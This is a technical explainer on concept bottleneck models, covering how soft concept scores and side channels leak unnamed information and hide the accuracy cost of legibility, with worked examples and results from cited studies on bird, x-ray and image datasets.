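# Side channels and leakage in concept-based models as a hidden cost of legibility

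## What is a concept bottleneck, and how can its cost be hidden?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts a list of properties that people have named and can check, such as "red wing" or "long beak", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. These properties are called concepts. The model is designed for legibility, so a person can read the list, compare it with the input and correct wrong entries. An ordinary neural network goes straight from the pixels of a photograph to the name of a bird, without producing such a list.

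Making a model legible usually lowers its accuracy. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) explains that it is often infeasible to write down a set of concepts that covers everything a task requires, so a model restricted to named concepts is less accurate than one that can use any information. Many newer designs recover the lost accuracy by letting unnamed information through. Some add a side channel, a separate path that carries information from the input around the concepts. In others, the concept scores themselves carry the extra information, which researchers call leakage. In both cases, someone who looks only at accuracy can no longer tell how much the model would lose if it used only named concepts.

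### From photograph to species

Models that make predictions through human-chosen concepts go back at least to 2009, when researchers tried them on faces and animals. End-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks. One of its two test tasks was to identify which of 200 species a bird in a photograph belonged to.

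The photograph x enters a concept predictor g, in this case a large image-recognition network. The predictor outputs 112 numbers, one per concept, and a high number for "black wing" means that a black wing is likely. These are the concept scores, written ĉ. The head f takes the 112 scores, and nothing else, and computes a total for each of the 200 species. In the bird model the head is a single linear layer, so each total is just a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant. The species with the highest total is the answer ŷ. In one line:

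ŷ = f(ĉ), where ĉ = g(x)

Koh and colleagues convert a network into a concept bottleneck model (CBM) by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that grows as a unit departs from the label people gave its concept. Most networks can be converted this way, and people have to label concepts only for the training images.

A soft concept score is a continuous number, such as 0.83 for "red wing". A hard score is the same prediction converted to 0 or 1, usually with a threshold of 0.5. Soft scores are more common because they bring a CBM's accuracy close to that of unrestricted models (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024, *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*). Papers do not use the two terms uniformly. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) defines them by what the head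 accepts at test time, while *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) also ties each term to a training method. A published comparison of "hard" and "soft" models may therefore also compare two training methods.

The list of concepts is useful partly because a person can change it. In an intervention, someone replaces a predicted concept value with their own, and the head recomputes the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by supplying the true labels. On their other task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird model's head takes raw scores, which have no natural 0 and 1, so they set a concept's score to the 5th percentile of its training values if the concept was absent and to the 95th if it was present.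 They also corrected related concepts together, so that one answer about wing colour fixed every wing-colour score.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Someone who builds a CBM has to decide what the head learns from, and Koh and colleagues compared three options.

- In independent training, the concept predictor learns to match the concept labels, and the head separately learns to get from the *true* concept labels to the species. The two parts meet only at test time, when the head has to work with predicted concepts.
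- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, in the same way. The head then learns from the predictor's outputs, errors included.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising a sum: the error on the species plus λ times the error on the concepts.

The weight λ sets how much the concepts count in training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. For the bird task, Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01.

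Unlike independent and sequential training, joint training feeds the error on the species back into the concept predictor, so a score may drift from its concept towards anything that helps to identify the species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for this by building CBMs with only one concept each and comparing each model with an oracle, a predictor that gets the true value of that concept. Independent and sequential models performed about as well as the oracle. Joint models did far better, so their scores must have carried more information about the species than the true concept value does.

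### The legibility cost

The standard of comparison is a black-box model, an unrestricted network trained on the same task. The legibility cost is the accuracy gap between the two:

legibility cost = accuracy of the black-box model − accuracy of a model that may use only named concepts

On the bird images, the black-box network of Koh and colleagues misclassified 17.5% of the test set. The independent CBM misclassified 24.0%, the sequential one 24.3% and the joint one 19.9%. The gap is 6.5 points for independent training but only 2.4 for joint training, which Koh and colleagues explain by saying that the joint model is "allowed to modify the concepts to improve task performance". Its concept accuracy doesn't reveal this, since it got 3.1% of the concepts wrong, against 3.4% for the other two. The joint model therefore scores best of the three CBMs on both task and concept accuracy, but these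 measures cannot settle whether using named concepts really lowers task accuracy by only 2.4 points.

The size of the gap also depends on which black-box model is used for comparison. A network that learned the concepts as a side task, without having to derive its answer from them, misclassified 16.2% of the birds. The joint CBM's error rate is 3.7 points higher than that network's.

A concept bottleneck does not always increase error. On the knee x-rays, the joint and sequential CBMs had a slightly lower error than the black-box network (0.418 against 0.441). This makes sense because radiologists use the same concepts when they assign the grade.

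### When the concepts leave something out

One source of the cost is an incomplete concept set. Mutual information gives a precise way to measure this incompleteness. It is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Identifying one of four equally common species takes two bits of information, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough.

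Let X be the input, C the true values of the named concepts and Y the correct label. Then

I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

Here H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known, and H(Y|X,C) is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known as well. The difference is the information about the label that the input adds to the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats a set of concepts as complete when this difference is close to zero. If the difference is larger, the set is incomplete, and no head can recover the missing information from the true concepts alone.

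Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts that pathologists read from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. If the input contains any information about the spread, I(Y;X|C) is above zero, and training rewards the model for passing that information to the head by any available route.

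Incompleteness and the legibility cost are different, so an accuracy gap is not by itself evidence that the vocabulary is missing concepts. In the 112-concept bird data, the concept set is complete because every species has its own profile of concept labels, and the true labels therefore determine the species. The independent CBM still loses 6.5 points because the predicted concepts contain mistakes, and a head trained on perfect labels is less accurate when given those mistakes.

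### One task, three accuracies

An invented example shows how the cost can be hidden. A dataset has 400 photographs, 100 each of species A, B, C and D, and the model uses two named concepts, "red wing" and "long beak". A and B both have red wings and long beaks and differ only in the shape of their tails, which neither concept describes. C has a long beak but no red wings, and D has neither. The concept predictor is always right once its scores are rounded to 0 or 1.

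| What the head receives | A correct | B correct | C correct | D correct | Accuracy | Gap from black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts only | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 75% | 24 points |
| Soft scores | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 90% | 9 points |
| Soft scores and a side channel | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99% | 0 points |
| (Black-box model) | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99% | – |

With hard concepts, the head receives the same pair of ones for every A and every B. It has to give all 200 birds the same answer, so it gets 100 of them wrong. With soft scores, suppose the "red wing" score tends to be near 0.95 for A and near 0.80 for B, because tail shape affected that score during training. Both scores round to 1, which is correct for the wing, but a head with a threshold of 0.88 can separate most of the As from the Bs. With a side channel, the concept scores don't need to encode tail shape,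 because a few extra unnamed units can carry it directly.

All three cases use the same concepts, with 100% concept accuracy. Identifying the species takes two bits of information. The true values of "red wing" and "long beak" supply one and a half, and the tail supplies the other half. Only the amount of unnamed information that reaches the species prediction changes, and as it grows, the accuracy gap shrinks from 24 points to nothing. Predicting from the named concepts alone still lowers accuracy by 24 points, but someone who saw only the model with the side channel would conclude that legibility doesn't reduce accuracy at all. That model may even rely less on the named concepts than before, because a side channel can carry information about wings and beaks as well as tails, and the accuracy would look the same.

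Real models show a similar pattern. Espinosa Zarlenga cut the bird concepts from 112 to 22 and trained two models. An independent CBM reached 47.61% accuracy, while a hybrid CBM, which added 500 unnamed units to the same 22 concepts, reached 73.31%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

The model can make up the missing accuracy with information that nobody can read, and the accuracy figure does not show this. Researchers can measure how much a model relies on such information. Debot and Marra count how often a model's answer stays the same when its side channel is disabled, and Parisini and colleagues estimate how much extra information the concept scores hold. Calling this reliance a hidden cost is an interpretation, and it does not imply that the model intends anything. Training lowers the error by any available route, while designers add side channels deliberately.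 Koh and colleagues suggested one in 2020 for incomplete concept sets, and warned that it would make clean interventions on a single concept impossible. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) traces a later design to the same need, because independent training with hard concepts limits leakage but lowers performance, and the side channel was a way to recover that performance.

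Some of what soft scores add is legitimate, since a score of 0.6 can record real doubt about a blurry wing. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) uses artificial data to separate this from leakage. When the concepts were designed to carry no information about the label, soft scores still gave high accuracy while hard scores fell to about 0.5, so the whole gain came from leakage. When the images were ambiguous, a method that used hard scores but tracked uncertainty also improved accuracy, and that gain was legitimate. If the concept set is incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga sees little sense in preferring a model without leakage to a more accurate one that uses the concepts in much the same way, since the model without leakage cannot fully explain the right answer either.

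### The datasets behind most of the evidence

CelebA and MNIST-Addition are two commonly used image collections. CelebA holds about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with labels such as "blond hair" and "beard". In Debot and Marra's experiments, these concepts are not sufficient for the task, for example predicting whether a person is young. In MNIST-Addition, the task is to add two handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits, so they are sufficient, and any difficulty lies in the arithmetic.

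The bird photographs come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which contains 11,788 images of 200 species with 312 labelled attributes. A single crowdworker labelled each image, and the labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, for example, every crow gets that label. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. Recent work such as *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) treats the 112-attribute version as complete and the 22-concept version as incomplete.

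"Complete" here describes a table of species profiles, not what a person can see in a given photograph. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted labels agree with the original ones on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The voted labels may give a tail pattern even when the tail is out of the frame. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels for each image, the best one named 37.5% of the species correctly, compared with the 70% or more usually reported for CBMs. They do not treat 37.5% as a ceiling, because the labels contain errors and a good image model may pick up real evidence that a yes-or-no label misses. A model trained on the voted labels can still score perfectly on concepts by recognising the species and reproducing its profile, without any evidence from the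 wing or the tail. The 6.5-point gap of the independent bird model may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost by relying on concepts that a person could check in the picture.

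## How can a concept score carry more than the concept it names?

A yes-or-no concept needs only two values, but a soft score can take any value between 0 and 1, so there is room in it for a second fact. Suppose a model has a single concept c, which is 1 if a bird has a red wing and 0 if it does not. The label y is 1 if the bird migrates and 0 if it stays. In this invented dataset all four combinations are equally common, so wing colour gives no help with migration. The model produces these scores:

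| Red wing (c) | Migrates (y) | Score | Score after rounding at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The rounded score matches the wing every time, so the concept accuracy is 100%. A nonlinear head can still predict migration without error from the unrounded score, by outputting "yes" for scores above 0.85 and for scores between 0.15 and 0.5. With the rounded score, the same head would be right only half the time, which is no better than chance. The soft score holds one bit about the wing, the concept it is named for, and a second bit about migration, which its name doesn't mention.

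A linear head that receives only this score does less well. It can place only one cut-off, and in ascending order the four scores belong to y = 0, 1, 0 and 1, so it gets at most three of the four groups right, or 75%. But most concept models have many scores, and the concepts often overlap. The scores in the table follow the formula 0.1 + 0.7c + 0.1y, so if a second score equals c, a linear head can subtract 0.7c from the first score and recover y exactly. Using a linear head therefore doesn't guarantee protection against codes of this kind, especially when it can combine 112 overlapping bird attributes.

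### Why joint training rewards such codes

Under joint training, a code like this lowers the total loss if it reduces the label error by more than λ times what it adds to the concept error. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which is −ln p for each example, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct value. If the score were 0.9 for every red wing and 0.1 for every other wing, the average concept error would be 0.105. The four-value code raises it to 0.164, because 0.8 and 0.2 are less confident. But the label error falls from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to almost nothing. The code adds λ × 0.059 to the total loss and removes about 0.693, so it lowers the total for any λ below about 12. The bird model's λ of 0.01 is far below that limit.

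Raising λ, the weight on concept accuracy, does not guarantee that leakage stops, because the model can encode the extra information in smaller differences between scores. Scores of 0.999 and 0.998 for a red wing are both nearly perfect, but they still differ, and the head can easily use the difference if it receives the raw scores, before the model maps them to the range from 0 to 1. On the raw scale, the two scores are 0.69 apart, only slightly less than the 0.81 between 0.9 and 0.8. In this example, no finite λ makes the code useless. In practice, however, training does not find every code that would reduce the loss, and a large λ often lowers task accuracy.

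The knee x-rays show how strong the effect can be at λ = 1. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested models that predict the arthritis grade from one concept at a time. The oracle, which gets the concept's true value, had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on which of the ten clinical concepts it received. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. The gap was largest for the tenth concept, where the error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the joint model's score. A joint model with all ten concepts reached 0.42, so this single score predicted the grade almost as well as the ten-concept model did.

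Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a case in which the size of the missing information is known. They used three independent yes-or-no facts, and the label was 1 if at least two of them were true. The input consisted of seven measurements from which a network could compute all three facts, but the CBM had only the first two as named concepts. Those two facts agree half the time, and their shared value is then the label. When they differ, the label depends on the third fact, so a head given only the first two can do no better than chance. The best possible accuracy from the true values of the two concepts is therefore 75%, and a network trained on those values reached it.

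The jointly trained CBM exceeded 90% for every λ up to 0.1. Mahinpei and colleagues also report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The CBM's AUC on the label was 0.999, against 0.875 for the network that received the true concepts. To find the source of the CBM's advantage, they tried to predict the third fact from each concept score separately. Both scores predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75, although neither concept was related to it in the data. Both scores also still predicted their own concepts well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98.

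An incomplete concept set made the leakage worse, but leakage also occurred with a complete set. When all three facts were named, each score still predicted the other two with an AUC of about 0.65. When one fact was missing, adding an unnamed third unit for it did not help. The unit did not reliably learn that fact across training runs, and the two named scores still predicted it with AUCs of nearly 0.7.

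### Leakage when the concept predictor never saw the task

In the knee x-ray tests of *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, the sequential models had a slightly lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and the same error on the tenth. Sequential training should prevent this, since nothing in it pushes label information into the scores.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested sequential training with concepts that should have been useless. The task was to classify MNIST's handwritten digits as odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. A head given those true values could do no better than 50%, but a head trained on the two soft scores classified 69% of the test images correctly.

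A classifier trained to recognize fours learns a boundary between "four" and "not a four", and an image's score depends on how far it lies from that boundary. Two images that are both clearly not fours can still get different scores because one lies nearer the boundary. The scores therefore reflect where images lie in relation to each other, which can be informative about things other than whether they are fours. Mahinpei and colleagues checked this by finding the single direction along which the digit images vary most. Position along that direction alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy. It also correlated at −0.72 with the score for "is a four" and at −0.67 with the score for "is a five", so both scores were rough measures of the digit's general shape.

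*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* reproduces the effect with points on a plane, where the geometry is easier to see. One dataset has four clusters, at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is true of the upper two clusters and the label is true of the clusters at −1 and 2, so the concept doesn't help predict the label. A concept predictor learns a boundary between the lower and upper pairs, and its score rises with height. From lowest to highest, the clusters correspond to the four combinations in the table at the start of this section, in the same order. A good concept classifier produces this code because the clusters lie at different distances from its boundary, even though nobody designed the code and no training signal rewarded it.

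The paper compared soft and hard scores using a simple head that finds the three training examples with the most similar scores and takes a majority vote. Because this head isn't trained, poor training could not distort the result.

| Test | Accuracy with soft scores | Accuracy with hard scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, concept unrelated to the label | 85.6% | 49.5% |
| Clusters for which the concept is always false | 98.1% | 47.4% |
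| Odd or even digits, with the two named digits removed | 67.3% | 50.5% |
| Odd or even digits, with all ten digits present | 64.2% | 59.6% |

In the first three tests, whose concepts carry no information about the label, hard scores do no better than guessing. The last row covers all ten digits. There, a head that can identify the two named digits can label those images correctly and guess on the other eight digits, which gives 60% accuracy. The hard scores achieved almost exactly that, and only the remaining 4.6 points came from leakage, so leakage can also be small when the concepts carry some information about the label.

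How much extra information a concept score carries also depends on technical choices unrelated to the concepts' meaning. In another artificial dataset, Mahinpei and colleagues used three mutually exclusive concepts whose true values predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A head trained on a concept predictor's raw outputs reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the input directly. When they used a standard function to scale the same kind of outputs to between 0 and 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. They conclude that such a model's accuracy is not a property of the relationship between the concepts and the task. In their medical example, a model's predicted probability of "increased tremors" may be an excellent guide to Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease are not strongly correlated in the data.

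Rounding has limits too, because many yes-or-no answers together can describe an image in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and invented concepts by cutting the space of possible images in two with random planes. An image had a concept if it fell on one side of that concept's plane. These concepts mean nothing to a person, yet the hard values of ten of them were enough to tell odd from even with 73.3% accuracy, and a hundred gave 78.3%. Soft scores raised these figures to 82.7% and 92.4%. With a hundred concepts, only the 14 points added by soft scores are leakage in the sense used here, because the 78.3% comes from the concepts' true values, however meaningless.

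### Where in the picture the scores come from

A score for "wing pattern" can pick up other information about the bird if the model computes it from more than the wing. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* examined this with saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel of an image influences a given output. The paper used three methods to compute them, on training images for which both a joint and an independent model had predicted the concept correctly. For both models, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not pick out the leg with any of the three methods.

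The same technique can estimate how much each concept contributes to the prediction of each species. The paper compared these estimates for the heads of its bird models with those for a head that received the true concepts, using R², the share of variation in one set of values that another set accounts for. R² was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model. Both heads weighted the concepts differently from the head that received the true concepts, and the joint model's head differed more.

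This evidence is weaker than the accuracy tests, and the paper itself warns that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks. A map that covers the whole bird can also arise without leakage. With the voted bird labels, a network can get "striped wing" right just by recognising the species. Its score then relies on the wrong part of the picture, but it need not contain anything beyond the value of the concept. The maps show that a model can predict a concept correctly without using the feature it names, but not how much extra information the score holds.

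### What happens when the list of concepts is long

The models so far used human labels for every concept, but many newer ones don't. A post-hoc CBM keeps a trained image network fixed and adds only the concept scores and a head. The list of concepts often comes from a language model, which can produce hundreds of phrases such as "pointed ears" when given the class names. The scores often come from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which turns each image or phrase into a list of d numbers, called an embedding, so that an image and a fitting description end up close together. In one common version of CLIP, d is 512.

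To score a concept, the model multiplies the image's embedding z by the phrase's embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the products. With K concepts, the phrase embeddings form the rows of a matrix C, and all the scores together are

s = Cz

Now suppose there are as many concepts as dimensions (K = d), and that no row of C is a combination of the others. Then C has an inverse, and the head can recover the entire embedding from the scores:

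z = C⁻¹s

For example, an embedding might consist of two numbers, (3, 1). If the concept "red wing" has the vector (1, 1) and "long beak" has (1, −1), their scores are 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. Half the sum of the scores is 3 and half their difference is 1, which recovers the original embedding. Renaming the concepts "senate" and "tribune" without changing their vectors leaves the arithmetic the same. If the new names come with new vectors, the head can still recover the embedding with different weights, provided the two vectors do not lie along the same line.

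The head does not have to perform this reconstruction as a separate step. Let V be the weights of a linear probe, the best linear classifier on the embedding itself. A head with weights W = VC⁻¹ computes Ws = VC⁻¹Cz = Vz, so it gives every class the same total as the probe for every image. It is therefore just as accurate as the probe, which uses no concepts. This argument no longer holds if the scores are rounded or if each class can use only a few concepts.

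In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) describe a "linearity problem" in which two linear layers in a row amount to one, whatever the numbers between them are labelled. On ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, linear concept bottleneck models exceeded 85% accuracy whether their concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. A linear probe on the same image network scored 91.3%.

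Their claim that the concept layer is redundant may not hold when there are fewer concepts than embedding dimensions. Two linear layers can never do more than a linear probe, and in this case the scores lose some directions of the embedding, so the model matches the probe only if the probe didn't need those directions. The choice of concepts can therefore still matter when the list is short.

### Random concepts in place of real ones

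Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, state a proposition about how many meaningless concepts are enough. Suppose that linear boundaries can separate the classes in the embedding space, and that someone draws the concept vectors at random. Then linear boundaries can also separate the classes in the space of concept scores, with high probability, once the number of concepts reaches some fixed multiple of d. In their notation the requirement is R = Ω(d), where R is the number of concepts. (They go on to show that a tree of smaller bottlenecks needs more random concepts than this, which is the basis of their own method for limiting leakage.)

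They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The concepts were phrases of one to five words drawn at random from an English word list, and CLIP embedded them like any other text. The model classified 63.5% of the images correctly with 8 phrases, 89.8% with 64, and 92.6% with 512. The linear probe reached 94.6%. A random phrase would almost never describe a given photograph, so this case is much like that of the missing fours and fives, where the true concepts were constant and all the useful information lay in small differences between scores.

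*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason, which the proposition does not, why 64 phrases did so well in a space of 512 dimensions: embeddings of real images do not fill the space evenly. If they all lie in a subspace of m dimensions, each embedding is z = Ua, where the d × m matrix U describes the subspace and a is a list of m numbers. The scores are then s = CUa. When the concept vectors are random and K is at least m, the matrix CU almost surely has full rank, so the head can recover a and, from it, the whole embedding. This means that m random concept vectors are almost surely enough, and m may be far smaller than d. If the scoring function also applies a reversible nonlinear function to the scores, a head that can undo it still recovers the whole embedding.

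A flat subspace is a strong assumption. Schmalwasser and colleagues also cite a result for curved surfaces, in which the number of random concepts needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. In that case the head may have to be nonlinear. There is evidence that image networks produce embeddings of this kind, though Schmalwasser and colleagues stress that this need not hold everywhere. In a CIFAR-100 experiment that does not depend on embeddings having this structure, they froze random concept vectors, trained only the head, and compared the result with post-hoc CBMs that used established concept lists, including lists from a language model. The random vectors did about as well as the same number of named concepts.

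### What this means for machine-generated concept lists

High accuracy with a long machine-generated list of concepts is weak evidence that the accuracy depends on what the concepts mean, since a list of nonsense could have produced most of it. Nor is it evidence that a given model ignores its concepts. Testing this requires a control, which is the same model with the same number of random phrases. Wang and Paschke ran this comparison on five datasets. The named concepts in the table come from LaBo, a method in which a language model proposes phrases for each class and an algorithm selects among them.

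| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases | LaBo concepts | Gain from LaBo (points) | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 60 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 1.73 | 94.59% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 200 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 2.48 | 77.53% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.15% | 84.62% | 5.47 | 95.00% |
| CUB (bird species) | 400 | 52.23% | 65.13% | 12.90 | 71.68% |
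| TinyImageNet (everyday objects) | 400 | 68.78% | 69.86% | 1.08 | 75.25% |

On three of the five datasets, real concepts improve on random phrases by less than three points. On TinyImageNet, accuracy is 69.86% with real concepts and 68.78% with random phrases, so it would be misleading to report the first figure as a success for the concepts. Birds are the clear exception, because the species look so alike that accuracy depends on which directions of the embedding the scores preserve, and phrases about plumage and beaks preserve more useful directions than random words do. The random-phrase result therefore doesn't prove that names are irrelevant in general, and its strength depends on the task and the length of the list.

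Tapli and colleagues argue that comparisons between relevant and irrelevant concepts should become standard. As a remedy, they propose computing the concept scores with a small nonlinear network instead of a single linear layer. With that change, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points. The choice of concepts now made a difference, but the scores could still have leaked information. Mahinpei and colleagues also used a nonlinear concept predictor in their digit experiment, and its scores still carried parity. Tapli and colleagues say that their final models need further tests for leakage.

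A gain over random phrases also does not show that each score tracks the phrase attached to it. In one of Wang and Paschke's examples, the model correctly identifies a belted kingfisher but lists "orange streaks" among its reasons, although the bird in the photograph has none. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the extent of this problem using artificial pictures of single shapes whose true colour, texture and form they knew. They trained one model on concept labels from an object detector, a program that searches a picture for whatever a phrase describes. The model's learned head classified essentially all the pictures correctly. When they replaced it with a head that applied the correct rule from true concepts to classes, accuracy dropped to 4%, compared with just under 3% for guessing among the 36 classes. The learned head had adapted to wrong concept scores, which could not be detected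 from the model's original accuracy.

The detector was trained on natural photographs and performed poorly on geometric shapes on a white background. Schmalwasser and colleagues also distinguish wrong concept scores from leakage, since either can occur without the other. But a trained head can hide both, and they needed the true concepts for each picture to detect wrong scores. Most machine-generated concept lists come without such labels, because people use them mainly to avoid labelling.

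## How do side channels carry information past the named concepts?

Unlike leakage, a side channel carries unnamed information outside the concept scores. The designs look very different, but Debot and Marra treat them as versions of one model with three parts. A concept predictor computes the named concepts from the input, a side-channel predictor computes something else from the same input, and a head combines the two:

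p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z), summed over all values of c and z

Here x is the input, such as a photograph, and y is a possible answer, such as a species. One set of values for all the named concepts is written c, and one value of the side channel is written z. The concept predictor assigns c the probability p(c|x) given x, and the side-channel predictor assigns z the probability p(z|x) given x. The last factor, p(y|c,z), is the probability that the head assigns to y given c and z.

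Of the four invented species in the first section, A and B both have red wings and long beaks and differ only in their tails. For one photograph, the concept predictor gives probability 0.9 to "red wing, long beak" and 0.1 to "no red wing, long beak", which is species C. The side channel is a single unnamed unit that responds to the tail, and it gives 0.8 to z = 1 (A's tail) and 0.2 to z = 0 (B's tail). The probability is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for A, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for B, and 0.1 for C. If the unit gave 0.5 to each value for every photograph, A and B would each get 0.45, because the named concepts are the same for both.

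Many models output fixed numbers instead of probabilities over several values, so the sum has only one term. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) write this simpler case as ŷ = f(g(x), r(x)) in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. This is the formula of an ordinary CBM, except that the head also takes r(x) as an input.

The general formula does not restrict what z contains. Debot and Marra note that concept-based models with a side channel can typically learn any mapping from inputs to answers, whatever the list of concepts. The main designs differ in the form of z and in what the head does with it.

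| Design | What the side channel outputs | What the head does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid CBM | Unnamed numbers | Reads them alongside the concept scores |
| Latent side-channel concepts | Unnamed yes-or-no values | Reads them alongside hard concepts |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | One number per class | Adds it to the concept model's total |
| Concept embedding model | Two vectors per concept | Mixes each pair according to the concept's score |
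| Rule-selecting model | The choice of a rule | Applies that rule to the concepts |

### Extra units beside the concepts

The hybrid CBM is the simplest design. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a layer with k units for the named concepts and γ further units without labels. In joint training, the concept error applies only to the k named units, while the free units learn whatever lowers the error on the answer. Nothing in this procedure makes the head use the concepts first. Someone who inspects the model sees the usual concept scores, plus γ numbers with no stated meaning.

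Zabounidis and colleagues tested how much the head of a hybrid model uses the named concepts. The training conditions were good, since the head received the true concept labels and the error on the answer could change only the free units and the head. At test time they scrambled the concept predictions by replacing each image's predictions with those of another, randomly chosen image. On the birds with the complete concept set, this reduced an ordinary CBM's accuracy from 75% to 2%, but the hybrid model's only from 79% to 75%. When they scrambled the free units instead, the hybrid model's accuracy fell to 4%. Almost all of its accuracy depended on the free units, even though the concept set was complete. On the knee x-rays, scrambling the concepts reduced the hybrid model's accuracy from 72% to 67% and the ordinary CBM's from 69% to 39%.

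The general formula computes c and z separately, so correcting a concept leaves z as it was. If the free units also hold a copy of the wing colour, the head receives a corrected score and an uncorrected copy. Marcou and colleagues address this by replacing p(c|x) · p(z|x) with a joint distribution p(c,z|x). They use a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution over all the raw scores, which includes a covariance for each pair of scores. For one concept and one free unit, a correction changes the expected raw score of the unit as follows:

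new mean of the unit = old mean + (covariance ÷ variance of the concept score) × change in the concept score

With a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, raising the concept's raw score by 2 raises the unit's by 1. The model then draws a 0 or 1 for each concept and each unit and passes these values to the head. Marcou and colleagues also add a training penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts are correct, which pushes the head to use the concepts.

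They tested the design on photographs of 50 kinds of animals, keeping only 9 of the 85 concepts. With 20 free units it reached 91.8% accuracy, against 68.2% for a CBM with hard concepts and 92.5% for a black-box model. But correcting a concept changes the free units only if the model has learned a covariance between them and that concept. Marcou and colleagues warn that a unit can vary with a concept across photographs without any covariance within the distribution for a single photograph. Correcting the concept then hardly changes the unit.

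### Unnamed yes-or-no concepts

A real number can hold a great deal of information, so one might try to limit the side channel by making its units binary. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this with "latent concepts", which are 0 or 1 like the named ones but which the model works out for itself. The named concepts are hard, so the scores cannot leak. Training maximises

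log p(c|x) + log Σ p(z|x) · p(y|c,z), with the sum over all values of z

The first term rewards correct concepts, and the second rewards correct answers computed from the true concepts together with the latent ones. Since the head already receives the true concepts, the latent ones improve this second term most by adding new information, although there is no penalty for repeating what the concepts contain. A hundred latent concepts have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, so at test time the model averages over 200 random draws instead of computing the full sum.

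Making the latent concepts binary does little in practice to limit the information they can carry. Havasi and colleagues used 100 latent concepts for the bird task, but identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, so eight latent concepts could encode the species. Their other task was to predict a hospital patient's early-warning score, a number from 0 to 15 based on vital signs such as blood pressure. Four bits can encode that score, and the model had 20 latent concepts.

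A person can inspect the latent concepts one by one and add any recognisable ones to the named list. Havasi and colleagues accept that some may be uninterpretable, and leave the task of making them understandable to future work. Their model also lets the user choose, for each prediction, whether to use the side channel. If the user leaves it out, a small network predicts the latent concepts from the named ones, so the answer depends on the image only through the named concepts.

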